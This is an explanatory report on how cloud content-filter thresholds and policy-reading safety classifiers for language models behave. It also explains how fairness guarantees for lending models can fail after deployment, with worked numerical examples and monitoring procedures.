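A content filter is a separate classifier that checks the text going into a language model, the text coming out, or both. Suppose the lender adds an assistant to its website to answer customers' questions. If the assistant uses a model from one of the large cloud companies, that company will probably offer a filter with a fixed list of harms and let the lender choose how strict to be about each.

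Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models grades the severity of harmful text as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks prompts and answers graded medium or high in any of the four main categories, though customers can change this threshold. Other checks, such as one for copyrighted text, are also on by default.

Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, instead grades text by confidence, meaning how likely it is to be harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four strengths. "None" blocks nothing, "low" blocks only text that the classifier labels harmful with high confidence, "medium" also blocks text labeled harmful with medium confidence, and "high" adds text labeled harmful with low confidence. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, the developer can set different strengths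 for prompts and answers, or have the filter report harmful text without blocking it. The filters do nothing until the developer creates a guardrail. The *Policy* page from Turbot, which makes cloud-management software, lists medium as the AWS console's preset for the five harm categories.

Google's Gemini API, through which developers use its models, also grades probability. Google's *Safety settings* lists four filter levels: off, block few, block some and block most. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Some other protections always stay on. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover.

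| Service | Main adjustable categories | What the filter grades | If the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Severity | Blocks medium and high |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Confidence | No guardrail |
| Gemini API (Google) | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous | Probability | Off |

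All three services can also check for prompts that try to get round the safety rules.

The filter level "low" is the most lenient active setting on Bedrock, where it describes the strength of the filter, but the strictest on Azure, where it describes the mildest text that the filter will block. A developer who copied "low" from one service to the other would get roughly the opposite of what they intended.

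Google has changed its default more than once. For PaLM, the model family before Gemini, the default blocked text with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe in some categories, such as sexual and violent content, and a low or higher probability in the derogatory and toxic categories. An earlier page for Gemini listed medium or higher as the default for every category. Google said this default was designed to work for most use cases. It now gives much the same reason for leaving the filters off, and adds that the models themselves have become safe enough. That may well be true, but a developer who never set a threshold could have lost a layer of filtering by upgrading to a newer model.

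Severity and probability can also lead to different decisions about the same text. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes a worse injury. A filter that uses only probability can block a mild insult with a high score and let through a possible death threat with a lower one. The default method in the version of the Gemini API for large organisations uses both scores, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, so two Google products may treat the same message differently.

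How each severity level is defined matters as much as which level is chosen. Microsoft's medium level for violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it, but its safe level covers violent terms used in history and education. Someone building a history tutor can't tell from these definitions whether the default setting will block a lesson, and would have to test it.

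A stricter setting can do harm. Suppose a customer tells the lender's assistant that their debts have led to thoughts of self-harm, and asks for help. Microsoft places a very similar message, about a bereavement, at the low severity level. The default threshold lets messages at that level through, so the assistant can respond with care. At the strictest threshold, the customer's message triggers an error. The error identifies the category, so the lender's software could show a helpline number instead, but the lender has to plan for that beforehand.

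### What moving a threshold does

Suppose the lender's assistant receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them truly harmful, and the filter grades them as follows.

| Probability of harm, as graded | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 60 | 150 |
| Low | 25 | 800 |
| Negligible | 15 | 8,830 |

Each threshold then gives a different mix of errors.

| Setting | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are harmful |
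|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 200 | 0 | – |
| Block few | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Block some | 40 | 170 | 48% |
| Block most | 15 | 970 | 16% |

Moving from "block few" to "block some" catches 60 more harmful messages and blocks 150 more harmless ones, or 2.5 for each extra catch. The next step catches only 25 more harmful messages and blocks another 800 harmless ones, or 32 for each extra catch. The lender should take that step only if missing a harmful message is at least 32 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That could be true of credible threats but not of swearing, so the lender has good reason to choose a setting for each category separately.

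The last column is the filter's precision, which depends on the base rate, as it does for loans. At "block some", the filter catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1.7% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 98% of the messages it blocks would be harmful. Its precision is 48% on the lender's messages, and would be about 8% if only 20 in 10,000 were harmful. A developer who reads that a filter has 98% precision should therefore check how much of the test set was harmful before expecting similar precision in use.

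### Classifiers that read a written policy

A fixed list cannot cover every rule a developer needs. The lender may want to stop its assistant from promising anyone a loan before a decision, and none of the categories in the table above covers this. It could train a classifier on its own examples. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a tool for creating custom categories this way. The lender could also give the rule itself to a language model.

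Llama Guard, which Meta first released in December 2023, is a language model that classifies user messages and model answers as safe or unsafe. The developer gives it a list of harm categories with definitions, followed by the conversation. If it classifies the text as unsafe, it also names the category. The developer can edit the list without retraining the model, but Meta trained it on one list, so a rule unlike anything on that list is harder for it to apply correctly.

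OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy the developer has written in ordinary language and reasons about how it applies before giving a label. The developer can read that reasoning to help find unclear wording in the policy, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

In its own evaluation, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. On this measure, it did better than gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the time. The measure is demanding because a model that is right 95% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 77% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning about each message takes time and computing power.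 Policy-reading models therefore make most sense for rules that change often or have few examples, and trained classifiers for stable rules applied to millions of messages.

Writing a clear policy is hard. "Do not promise approval" clearly forbids "You will get this loan", but it is less clear whether it forbids "People with your income usually get approved", which a hopeful customer might take as a promise. If the lender's staff disagree about that sentence, no model can label it correctly. The lender could have two people label a few hundred answers separately, rewrite the policy wherever they disagree, and then measure the model against their labels. It would need to repeat the measurement after every change to the policy, because a new sentence about one case can affect how the model treats others.

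### Uneven errors across languages and dialects

Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four main categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing.

Dialects within a language can cause the same problem. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as those by other people. The training labels were part of the cause. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. Those classifiers are older than the commercial filters described here, so the gap may differ in size, but any filter that learns from human labels can pick up the same errors.

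An overall error rate can hide such a gap. Suppose 90% of the lender's harmless messages are in English and 10% are in Polish, and the filter wrongly blocks 1.5% of the English ones and 5% of the Polish ones. The overall rate of 1.85% looks fine, but Polish speakers are more than three times as likely as English speakers to have a harmless question refused. A more lenient threshold for Polish would reduce those refusals but also let through more harmful messages in Polish.

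To find such gaps, the lender can count errors separately for each language, as it would for groups of loan applicants. Finding enough harmful messages is difficult. If the filter catches about 80% of them, the lender needs around 62 harmful Polish messages to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. If 2% of messages are harmful, its staff would have to read and label about 3,100 messages in Polish, and as many in each other language.

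## Checking whether a guarantee survives deployment

To conclude from a fairness test that next year's applicants will fare as well as the people in the test data, a lender has to make assumptions that no toolkit can confirm from those data alone:

- New applicants resemble past ones.
- The records are right about who repaid.
- The loans do not leave borrowers worse off later.
- The lender knows which group each applicant belongs to.
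- The model in use is the one the lender tested, and it alone makes the decision.
- Nobody picked the test because the model would pass it.

These apply whether the lender retrained its model, set group thresholds or ran a Seldonian test. All except the second also apply to demographic parity, which does not depend on repayment.

### Changing populations

Suppose the lender lowers group B's threshold until it approves 160 of the 200 repayers and 120 of the 300 non-repayers. The model then meets both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The lender keeps the same thresholds, and a year later group B's 500 applicants have changed in one of two ways.

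In one case, a large employer has closed and only 150 applicants would repay. In the other, 200 would still repay, but more of them have thin credit files (short borrowing histories), which make the model's predictions less accurate. At launch, the model approved 95 of the 100 repayers with long histories and 65 of the 100 with thin files. Now 160 of the 200 repayers have thin files. At the same rates, the model approves 38 of the 40 with long histories and 104 of the 160 with thin files, or 142 in total.

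| | Group A | Group B at launch | B, fewer repay | B, more thin files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 480 of 600 | 160 of 200 | 120 of 150 | 142 of 200 |
| Non-repayers approved | 80 of 400 | 120 of 300 | 140 of 350 | 120 of 300 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 56% | 52% | 52% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 86% | 57% | 46% | 54% |

Both changes create a gap of about four percentage points in selection rates, so a lender that watches only approvals cannot tell them apart. Equal opportunity still holds after the first change but not after the second.

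Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general rule behind the first case. If only the base rates change, and repayers and non-repayers in each group otherwise look as they did before, true and false positive rates stay the same, so equalized odds still holds. The selection rate does change, because it equals $p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR$, where $p$ is the base rate. Each point that $p$ moves changes the selection rate by $TPR - FPR$ points, which is 0.4 in group B and 0.6 in group A. Demographic parity would have held after group B's ten-point fall only if group A's base rate had fallen by 6.7 points at the same time. A lender that expects a recession to hit one group harder therefore has a practical reason to choose equalized odds. That reason is weaker if the recession also changes what repayers look like, for example by using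 up their savings.

A lender committed to demographic parity can reset its thresholds without waiting to see who repays. Asiaee and Aryan's method first estimates the new base rates from unlabelled applications. A simple way to estimate a base rate, $p$, is to solve the selection-rate formula for it. An approval rate of 52% gives (0.52 − 0.40) ÷ 0.40, or 30%, which is correct in the first case. In the thin-file case, the same calculation gives about 31%, but 40% of the applicants would repay.

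Evidence from real populations is mixed. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, trained models to predict income from US census data. A model adjusted to meet demographic parity in one state could violate it in another, and neither accuracy nor fairness changed in a predictable direction. Time mattered much less than location, as models trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018 but their parity gaps stayed almost constant. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) looks at the same four years state by state and gives an example in which the violation may grow. Changes in individual states may cancel out in the national figures.

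Fairness can also drift quickly when prices change. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor revalues each area every three years. Assessments had long been too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. The distortion shrank by nearly a fifth while the 2017 values were still in force. Price changes had made the tax fairer without any change in assessments, but they could as easily have made it less fair.

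Some methods allow for a change that the user can describe in advance. The Shifty algorithms, which Stephen Giguere and colleagues published in 2022, extend the Seldonian test to shifts in a demographic attribute. The user sets a range for the share of people with each value of the attribute, and the algorithm returns a model only if it passes the test for every mix in that range. If the lender expected thin files to make up between 50% and 80% of group B's repayers, the test would have to allow for a true positive rate of 0.71 in that group. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would reject the model described above. The guarantee no longer holds if the share reaches 90%, or if the characteristics of people with thin files change.

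Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee but not the claim that it involves no loss of accuracy. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose another training method. Its guarantee covers a range of group sizes and doesn't require the user to know the sizes at deployment.

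### Biased records

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are only as reliable as the records of who repaid. Suppose the branches serving group B record a default after one late payment, while group A's branches wait for three. In group B, 40 of the 200 people who repay in full then count as defaulters, and the model learns to refuse people like them. It approves 128 of the 160 recorded repayers but only 8 of the other 40.

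The true positive rate calculated from the records is 128 ÷ 160 = 0.80, the same as group A's, but the actual rate is 136 ÷ 200 = 0.68. Enforcing equal opportunity doesn't help the 40 misrecorded repayers, because the software counts refusing them as correct. Random recording errors would distort this measure less, because if the 40 resembled the other repayers, the model would approve about 80% of them too.

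No metric computed from the same records can reveal the problem, so the lender needs a second source. For example, staff could read the payment histories behind 100 recorded defaults in each group. In group B, they would find that about 12 of the 100 borrowers had repaid.

Accurate records can also measure the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it understated Black patients' needs. Poor data can affect lending even when the label is sound. Liu cites a 2021 study by Blattner and Nelson, who traced disparities in credit scores to noisier data on minority and low-income borrowers rather than to the scoring model.

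### Delayed effects

A criterion can hold exactly, on good data, and still hurt the group it was supposed to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simple model of lending, in which borrowers gain credit-score points if they repay and lose more if they default. A simulation in the paper, based on US credit scores from 2003, uses a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

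If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. When it only maximises profit, it refuses everyone whose score a loan would be expected to lower, along with some people whom a loan would help.

Black applicants made up 18% of the simulated population and had lower scores on average. Under demographic parity, the bank equalised approval rates mostly by raising the rate for Black applicants, because changing decisions for the smaller group cost it less. This meant lending to many Black applicants whose chance of repaying was below two-thirds, and the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on Black applicants' scores as profit maximisation.

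The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity caused no average decline, because a bank facing such losses lends less to everyone. Liu and colleagues find no criterion that is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can make the bank approve fewer people from that group than it would without a constraint.

With the same gains and losses, the lender's original model already lowers scores in group B by an average of 6 points per applicant. The 140 borrowers who repay gain 75 points each and the 90 who default lose 150 each, a net loss of 3,000 points across 500 applicants. Lowering the threshold to equalise approval rates adds 20 borrowers who repay and 30 who default, which doubles the average loss to 12 points.

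The model may be too pessimistic about lending more, because it covers a single round of decisions and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. A refused applicant who turns to a more expensive lender may end up worse off than the model assumes. Liu and colleagues also show that constraints help in more situations when the bank systematically underestimates a group's scores, since the bank then starts out lending too little to that group.

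The lender can check what happens to its own borrowers by comparing their credit scores a year later with those of similar applicants it refused. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) builds such effects into the constraint. Its algorithm, ELF, keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a level the user sets. To use ELF, the lender would need data on how earlier decisions worked out, which it won't have for a new kind of loan.

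### Guessed group membership

Lenders that do not record race sometimes infer it from surnames and addresses. The resulting errors can shrink a measured gap or inflate it.

The original model approves 560 of 1,000 people in group A (56%) and 230 of 500 in group B (46%). If the inference puts 100 people from each group in the other, and its mistakes are unrelated to approval, the apparent group A has 504 + 46 = 550 approvals, or 55%. The apparent group B has 56 + 184 = 240, or 48%. The measured gap is then seven percentage points instead of ten.

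Mistakes based on addresses are unlikely to be so neutral. The members of group A whom the method puts in group B tend to live in the same areas as group B, and if those areas are poorer, the model probably approves fewer of them. Say it approves 36 of these 100, and 66 of the 100 members of group B whom the method puts in group A because they live in richer areas. Apparent group B then has 36 + 164 = 200 approvals (40%) and apparent group A has 524 + 66 = 590 (59%). The measured gap is 19 points, almost twice the real one.

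Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) set out to explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why methods that assign each person to one group tend to exaggerate disparities. They propose instead counting each person partly in each group, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of a member. The resulting estimate of the disparity is right if approval is unrelated to group among people with the same surname and address. If the model treats group B worse even within a neighbourhood, the estimate will be too low.

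The lender can check either method by asking a random sample of applicants to volunteer their group, then comparing the gap computed from their answers with the gap the method gives for the same applicants. Those who answer may not be representative, so the response rates in each area matter too.

### Combined systems and changed software

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that components which are fair in isolation do not necessarily make a fair system. Suppose a lender puts every application through a fraud check and a credit model, and each passes 80% of the repayers in each group. Both meet equal opportunity when the lender tests them separately on all applicants.

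In group A, the two checks reject the same 120 of 600 repayers, so 480 get a loan and the system's true positive rate is 0.80. In group B, each check rejects a different 40 of the 200 repayers, so only 120 get a loan and the rate is 0.60.

The lender can avoid this by testing the second check only on people who passed the first. If both groups then have equal rates at each stage, their final rates are also equal, because each group's final rate is the product of its stage rates. The lender still needs to measure the final decisions, because loan officers may override the models.

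Software changes can alter a model's decisions even when nobody retrains it. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran fixed models with different numerical settings. One was a language model with 24 billion parameters that predicted who was employed. Compressing its numbers to an 8-bit format raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. The gap exceeded that tolerance again when the compressed model selected as many people as the original, so compression had not made the model fairer.

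Among the smaller models, reduced-precision settings like these changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, and none of the other 43. Changing only the arithmetic altered no verdict in the tests that Zhang and Chu planned in advance. Such changes are unlikely to alter the verdict for a lender that passes by a comfortable margin, but a lender that only just passes should repeat the test on the exact system it will run.

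### Searching for a passing result

Someone who wants a model to pass can keep changing the test. The lender's original model has a ten-point gap in selection rates, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.05. But in about 18% of random samples containing a fifth of the 1,500 records, the measured gap will be 0.05 or less. If the lender draws ten such samples and reports the best, it has about an 86% chance of a pass. The lender could also switch from equalized odds difference to AIF360's average odds difference, which is already 0.

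*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) relays a warning that rules letting companies report fairness gains on training data would invite manipulation, or "D-hacking".

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much freedom an evaluator has without changing the metric. They trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance, and scored each one under 28 evaluation plans. The plans varied in three ways:

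- whether they compared every racial group or only the majority with everyone else;
- whether they left out small groups;
- which people they covered, such as everyone, US citizens or residents of Los Angeles.

The metric was always Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores across plans were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical spread scored 0.64 when the plan included all groups and all the data, and 0 under another plan.

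Simson and colleagues' figures are better evidence of how much a dishonest evaluator could manipulate the results than of how much freedom an honest one has. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a metric that reports the largest gap between groups can reach 1 because of one or two people. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out.

Reasonable analysts can also disagree about what a fair result would look like. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulates cities in which an algorithm treats everyone fairly, then tests whether each city's gap is larger than chance would produce in an imagined fair world. When outcomes in that world depended only on merit, the test wrongly flagged 15.9% of the cities as unfair. This fell to 5.3% when the imagined world also included the cities' harmless geographic clustering. But allowing for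 more clustering than necessary hides real unfairness. The least flexible version of one such test detected 55% of unfair systems, while the most flexible detected 11%.

The lender can remove much of this freedom by writing down the groups, metric, tolerance, exclusions and data split before anyone sees a score. Zhang and Chu recommend declaring the numerical settings as well, and reporting the range of results across all acceptable settings.

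### A monitoring procedure

Existing rules mostly tie audits to the calendar or to changes in the software. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Liu argues that changes in the market should trigger audits instead, since fairness in Cook County changed between updates. A lender can combine scheduled and triggered audits by checking the data it can observe every month and investigating when something changes.

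Monthly gaps are noisy, and a small lasting change may never stand out in any one month. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a running total, known as a CUSUM, to catch gradual change. Each month adds the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance plus a little slack:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - \text{tolerance} - \text{slack}\right)$$

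With a tolerance of 0.05, slack of 0.01 and an alert level of 0.10, a steady gap of 0.08 adds 0.02 a month to the running total and triggers an alert in the sixth month. A gap of 0.16 triggers one in the second. The paper tested its rule only on simulated drift, so these settings are a starting point. With 150 applicants a month, noise alone would set off alerts fairly often. The lender should simulate a stable model at its own monthly volume and raise the alert level until false alarms are rare.

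Software can automate part of this checking. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) check fairness while a system runs, because proving it in advance is often infeasible. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that adds an editor for fairness rules and plots the results over time.

A schedule for the lender might look like this:

| What to recompute | How often | Trigger | Response |
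|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate in each group | Monthly | Running total passes the alert level | Find out which applicants changed |
| Mix of applicants, such as the share with thin files | Monthly | Share leaves the range covered by the last test | Test again on recent applicants |
| True and false positive rates | Quarterly, on loans old enough to judge | Gap exceeds the tolerance by more than sampling error explains | Retrain |
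| Sample of recorded defaults | Yearly | Error rates differ between groups | Correct the records, then retrain |
| Borrowers' later credit scores | Yearly | Average falls in a group | Reconsider the criterion or threshold |
| Inferred against self-reported groups | Yearly | The two gaps disagree | Replace or correct the inference |
| Final decisions on a saved set of applications | After any change to software or process | Decisions change | Repeat the fairness test before release |

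The third row is the hardest to fill in, because the lender does not see whether refused applicants would have repaid. One solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold. Some of them will default, so the lender should limit the size of these loans.

A change in selection rates does not by itself require retraining. If only the base rates have changed, new thresholds may be enough to restore demographic parity, and a lender that chose equalized odds may not need to do anything.

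Retraining on fresh data does not always help. When Cook County introduced a new machine-learning model in its southern suburbs in 2023, prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest. The new assessments were too high there, and overall accuracy did not improve. The lender should compare the old and new models on the most recent loans with known outcomes, kept out of training, before replacing the old one.

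## How default settings decide policy

A developer who doesn't name a fairness criterion often gets the default set by whoever wrote the toolkit. If the developer works for a lender, the lender's managers may never hear of that default, and its applicants have no way of finding out.

### What each tool enforces if the user specifies nothing

Four tools that adjust a finished model's decisions have different default criteria. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer equalises selection rates and maximises accuracy within that limit. Cruz and Hardt's error-parity package defaults to equalized odds with a tolerance of zero, according to socialfoundations' *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*. Reject option classification in AIF360 keeps the difference in selection rates within 0.05. MathWorks' fairnessThresholder uses a version of the same method, but requires the other groups' selection rate divided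 by the reference group's to be between 0.8 and 1.25. The 0.8 is the figure in the four-fifths rule.

The table applies these defaults to the loan example and to a much more selective lender, which approves 5% of group A and 1% of group B.

| Tool | Default criterion | Loan example (56% and 46%) | Selective lender (5% and 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, ThresholdOptimizer | Equal selection rates | Fails | Fails |
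| error-parity | Equalized odds, tolerance 0 | Fails (both gaps are 0.10) | Depends on the error rates |
| AIF360, reject option | Difference in selection rates within 0.05 | Fails (−0.10) | Passes (−0.04) |
| MathWorks, fairnessThresholder | Ratio of selection rates from 0.8 to 1.25 | Passes (0.82) | Fails (0.20) |

AIF360 would change some of the first lender's decisions to bring the gap down to 0.05, while MathWorks' function would leave them all as they are. For the selective lender, MathWorks' function would change some decisions and AIF360 would change none.

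The verdicts reverse because the gap allowed by the ratio rule shrinks as selection rates fall, while the gap allowed by the difference rule stays fixed. If group A's rate is $r$, the difference rule lets group B's rate drop to $r - 0.05$ and the ratio rule lets it drop to $0.8r$. These are equal when $r$ is 25%. Above that, the difference rule is stricter. At the lender's 56%, it requires at least 255 approvals among group B's 500 applicants, compared with 224 under the ratio rule. The lender approves 230, so it passes only the ratio rule. At a rate of 5%, the difference rule would accept a lender that approved nobody in group B. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between a difference and a ratio as seemingly innocuous but potentially having an impact.

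The lender's present decisions fail the default criteria of both Fairlearn and error-parity, but the two tools' corrections would harm different people. This comparison assumes that each tool receives only the model's yes-or-no decisions. Fairlearn's default would leave group A alone and raise group B's selection rate to 56% by approving a random 18.5% of the people the model refuses there. On average, that would add 11 borrowers who would repay and 39 who would not. error-parity's default would leave group B alone and randomize decisions in group A. As calculated earlier, this would mean 60 fewer loans to people who would repay and 40 more to people who would not.

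Both results assume that a bad loan costs the same as refusing someone who would have repaid. This too is a default, since error-parity sets both costs to 1 unless the user changes them. If the lender raised the cost of a bad loan to 4 and left the other at 1, the lowest-cost way to reach exact equalized odds from the same yes-or-no decisions would be to refuse everyone.

MathWorks' function also presets the reference group (the most frequent one) and the positive outcome (the second class in sorted order). With two groups, the choice of reference makes no difference, because the upper limit of the passing range, 1.25, is 1 ÷ 0.8, the lower limit. The choice of outcome can change the result. The selective lender refuses 95% of group A and 99% of group B, a ratio of 1.04, so it would pass if the label for refusal sorted second.

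The function offers four metrics, each with its own default range. The lender passes only the one that MathWorks made the default. It fails the other three because its gap in selection rates, gap in true positive rates and average absolute odds difference are all 0.10, above the default limit of 0.05.

An empty threshold is also easy to misread, because the function returns one both when the original decisions already meet the limits and when no threshold can meet them. The developer has to calculate the ratio separately to find out which is true.

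### How presets spread

The limits of −0.05 and 0.05 were already in an early version of AIF360's source code. The method's documentation states them without giving a reason.

Lale, a Python library that wraps AIF360's methods, uses the same default metric and limits. So does AIF360's R version, which has them in both the function's definition and the worked example, as RDocumentation's *reject_option_classification* shows. All three packages even share a spelling mistake, describing the method as favouring "unpriviliged" groups. The copying is understandable, since a wrapper ought to behave like the original, but it means that agreement among the three packages is not independent support for AIF360's 0.05.

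Lale also adds its own settings. By default, it removes the sensitive attribute before preparing the data, which is the recommended setting. An optional repair level replaces the limits with one minus the chosen level, so a level of 0.8 allows a gap of 0.20 in either direction. Someone who entered 0.8 to apply the four-fifths rule would get a very different test.

Tutorials also spread presets. AIF360's own notebook, *demo reject option classification*, explicitly sets the default metric and limits, as though the user had picked them. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a public credit-scoring project that contains one of the notebook's comments word for word, along with the same metric and AIF360's default search settings. The developer may have considered those values and agreed with them, but the code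 doesn't show whether they did.

Unfinished software can have a similar effect, because its users get whichever definition the programmers implemented first. In Microsoft's .NET version of Fairlearn's constraint class, *Reductions\UtilityParity.cs*, the code calculates violations from average predictions, which suits demographic parity. According to a comment in the code, other parity methods will need an addition that nobody had yet made.

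### Which metrics developers use

Das and colleagues searched GitHub for projects using any of 13 Python fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidate repositories, 204 used one of the libraries, and about 70% of those were for learning or exploration. The other 60 dealt with practical problems such as credit approval, hospital stays and police use of force.

| Type of metric | Share of the 60 applied projects |
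|---|---|
| Utility metrics, such as counts of false positives | 83% |
| Group fairness metrics | 17% |
| Individual fairness metrics | None |
| Subgroup fairness metrics | None |
| Metrics that cover both groups and individuals | None |

Their breakdown of the group metrics lists five projects under separation, four under independence and none under sufficiency, the family that includes predictive parity.

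The 83% does not mean that most projects ignored fairness, because a developer who compares the true positive rate across groups is measuring equal opportunity by hand, but the rate itself may count as a utility metric. However, one of the functions in this category only converts data into another format and has nothing to do with fairness. The missing subgroup metrics are a clearer sign that some unfairness goes unmeasured. The sample also leaves out companies' private code and applied projects with only one contributor, so it may not represent lenders.

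For many projects, the choice of algorithm probably decides more than any preset does. Methods that adjust a finished model's outputs, like the four in the first table, made up only 17% of the bias-reduction methods in use. Resampling methods made up 21%, and they include reweighing, whose formula leaves no choice of criterion. Among the credit-approval projects, some methods acted on the data, some on the training and some on the outputs.

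### Whether a preset works as regulation

The argument that defaults can act as regulation is older than fairness toolkits. Rajiv Shah and Christian Sandvig made it about wireless routers in an article reprinted by a journal in 2008. They used a database of 400,000 routers and their own survey of 1,996 in Chicago. Between 96% and 99% of users kept a setting that the manufacturer had already made, but only 28% to 57% made the same change themselves when advised to. They concluded that default settings are the law for people who lack the skill to change them. They also found inconclusive evidence that people in poorer and less educated areas changed defaults less often.

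Applied to fairness toolkits, the argument is that developers keep the presets and the presets affect who gets a loan, so the people who write a toolkit make lending policy. Unlike a regulator, they don't have to consult anyone or explain the rule, and they may not know that lenders are using it. The presets do affect who gets a loan, as the four defaults show. The claim that developers keep them is weaker, because most of the evidence that people keep defaults comes from other fields.

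That evidence is strong on average but very uneven. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, on decisions such as organ donation and retirement saving. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two were negative.

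Two findings in this research suggest that toolkit presets could be influential. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people take them as a recommendation. Developers may well see a value that IBM or Microsoft has put in its software that way, particularly those in Das and colleagues' study who went online to ask which method they should use. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that default effects shrink or vanish when people take longer to decide, and most of the practitioners who answered Deng and colleagues' question wanted the fastest fix available.

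Research on home routers gives little evidence that experts resist defaults. Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, surveyed 392 people, 42% of whom had studied or worked in information technology. They estimated that 91% of participants' routers ran on default settings. If that estimate covers the whole sample, about three-quarters of the technical group's routers were on the defaults even if every exception belonged to that group. Many participants did change the default password, though, perhaps because they understood why it mattered. Knowing about networks is also different from knowing about fairness. Among the practitioners Balayn and colleagues studied, those with the most experience of fairness methods were the least likely to accept a toolkit uncritically, but the study did not look at presets separately.

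Whether a company keeps a default can depend more on its interests than on its developers' expertise. The legal scholar Willis compared a default for retirement savings with one for bank overdrafts, and found that defaults fail to stick when firms have a motive to oppose them and access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. A lender is in a stronger position than Willis's banks because it can change a toolkit's preset with one line of code. It has a motive to widen the limits or switch to a ratio if its model fails AIF360's default, and no reason to look further if its model passes MathWorks' default. A preset is therefore a poor substitute for regulation, since companies are most likely to change it when complying would cost them money.

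These studies give no direct evidence about fairness toolkits, because none of them changed a toolkit's preset and measured what developers did. Das and colleagues recorded which metrics projects used, but not whether anyone chose them. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners and found that habit was the strongest predictor of how often they used fairness toolkits, well ahead of their stated intentions. This is consistent with people repeating what they did last time, but the survey asked about use of the toolkits, not about their settings.

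Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could give developers the same loan data and randomly assign each one a toolkit that defaults to demographic parity, one that defaults to equalized odds, or one with no default. With about 50 developers per version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in the meta-analysis, where a preset would raise the share of developers who enforced a criterion from 50% to 77%.

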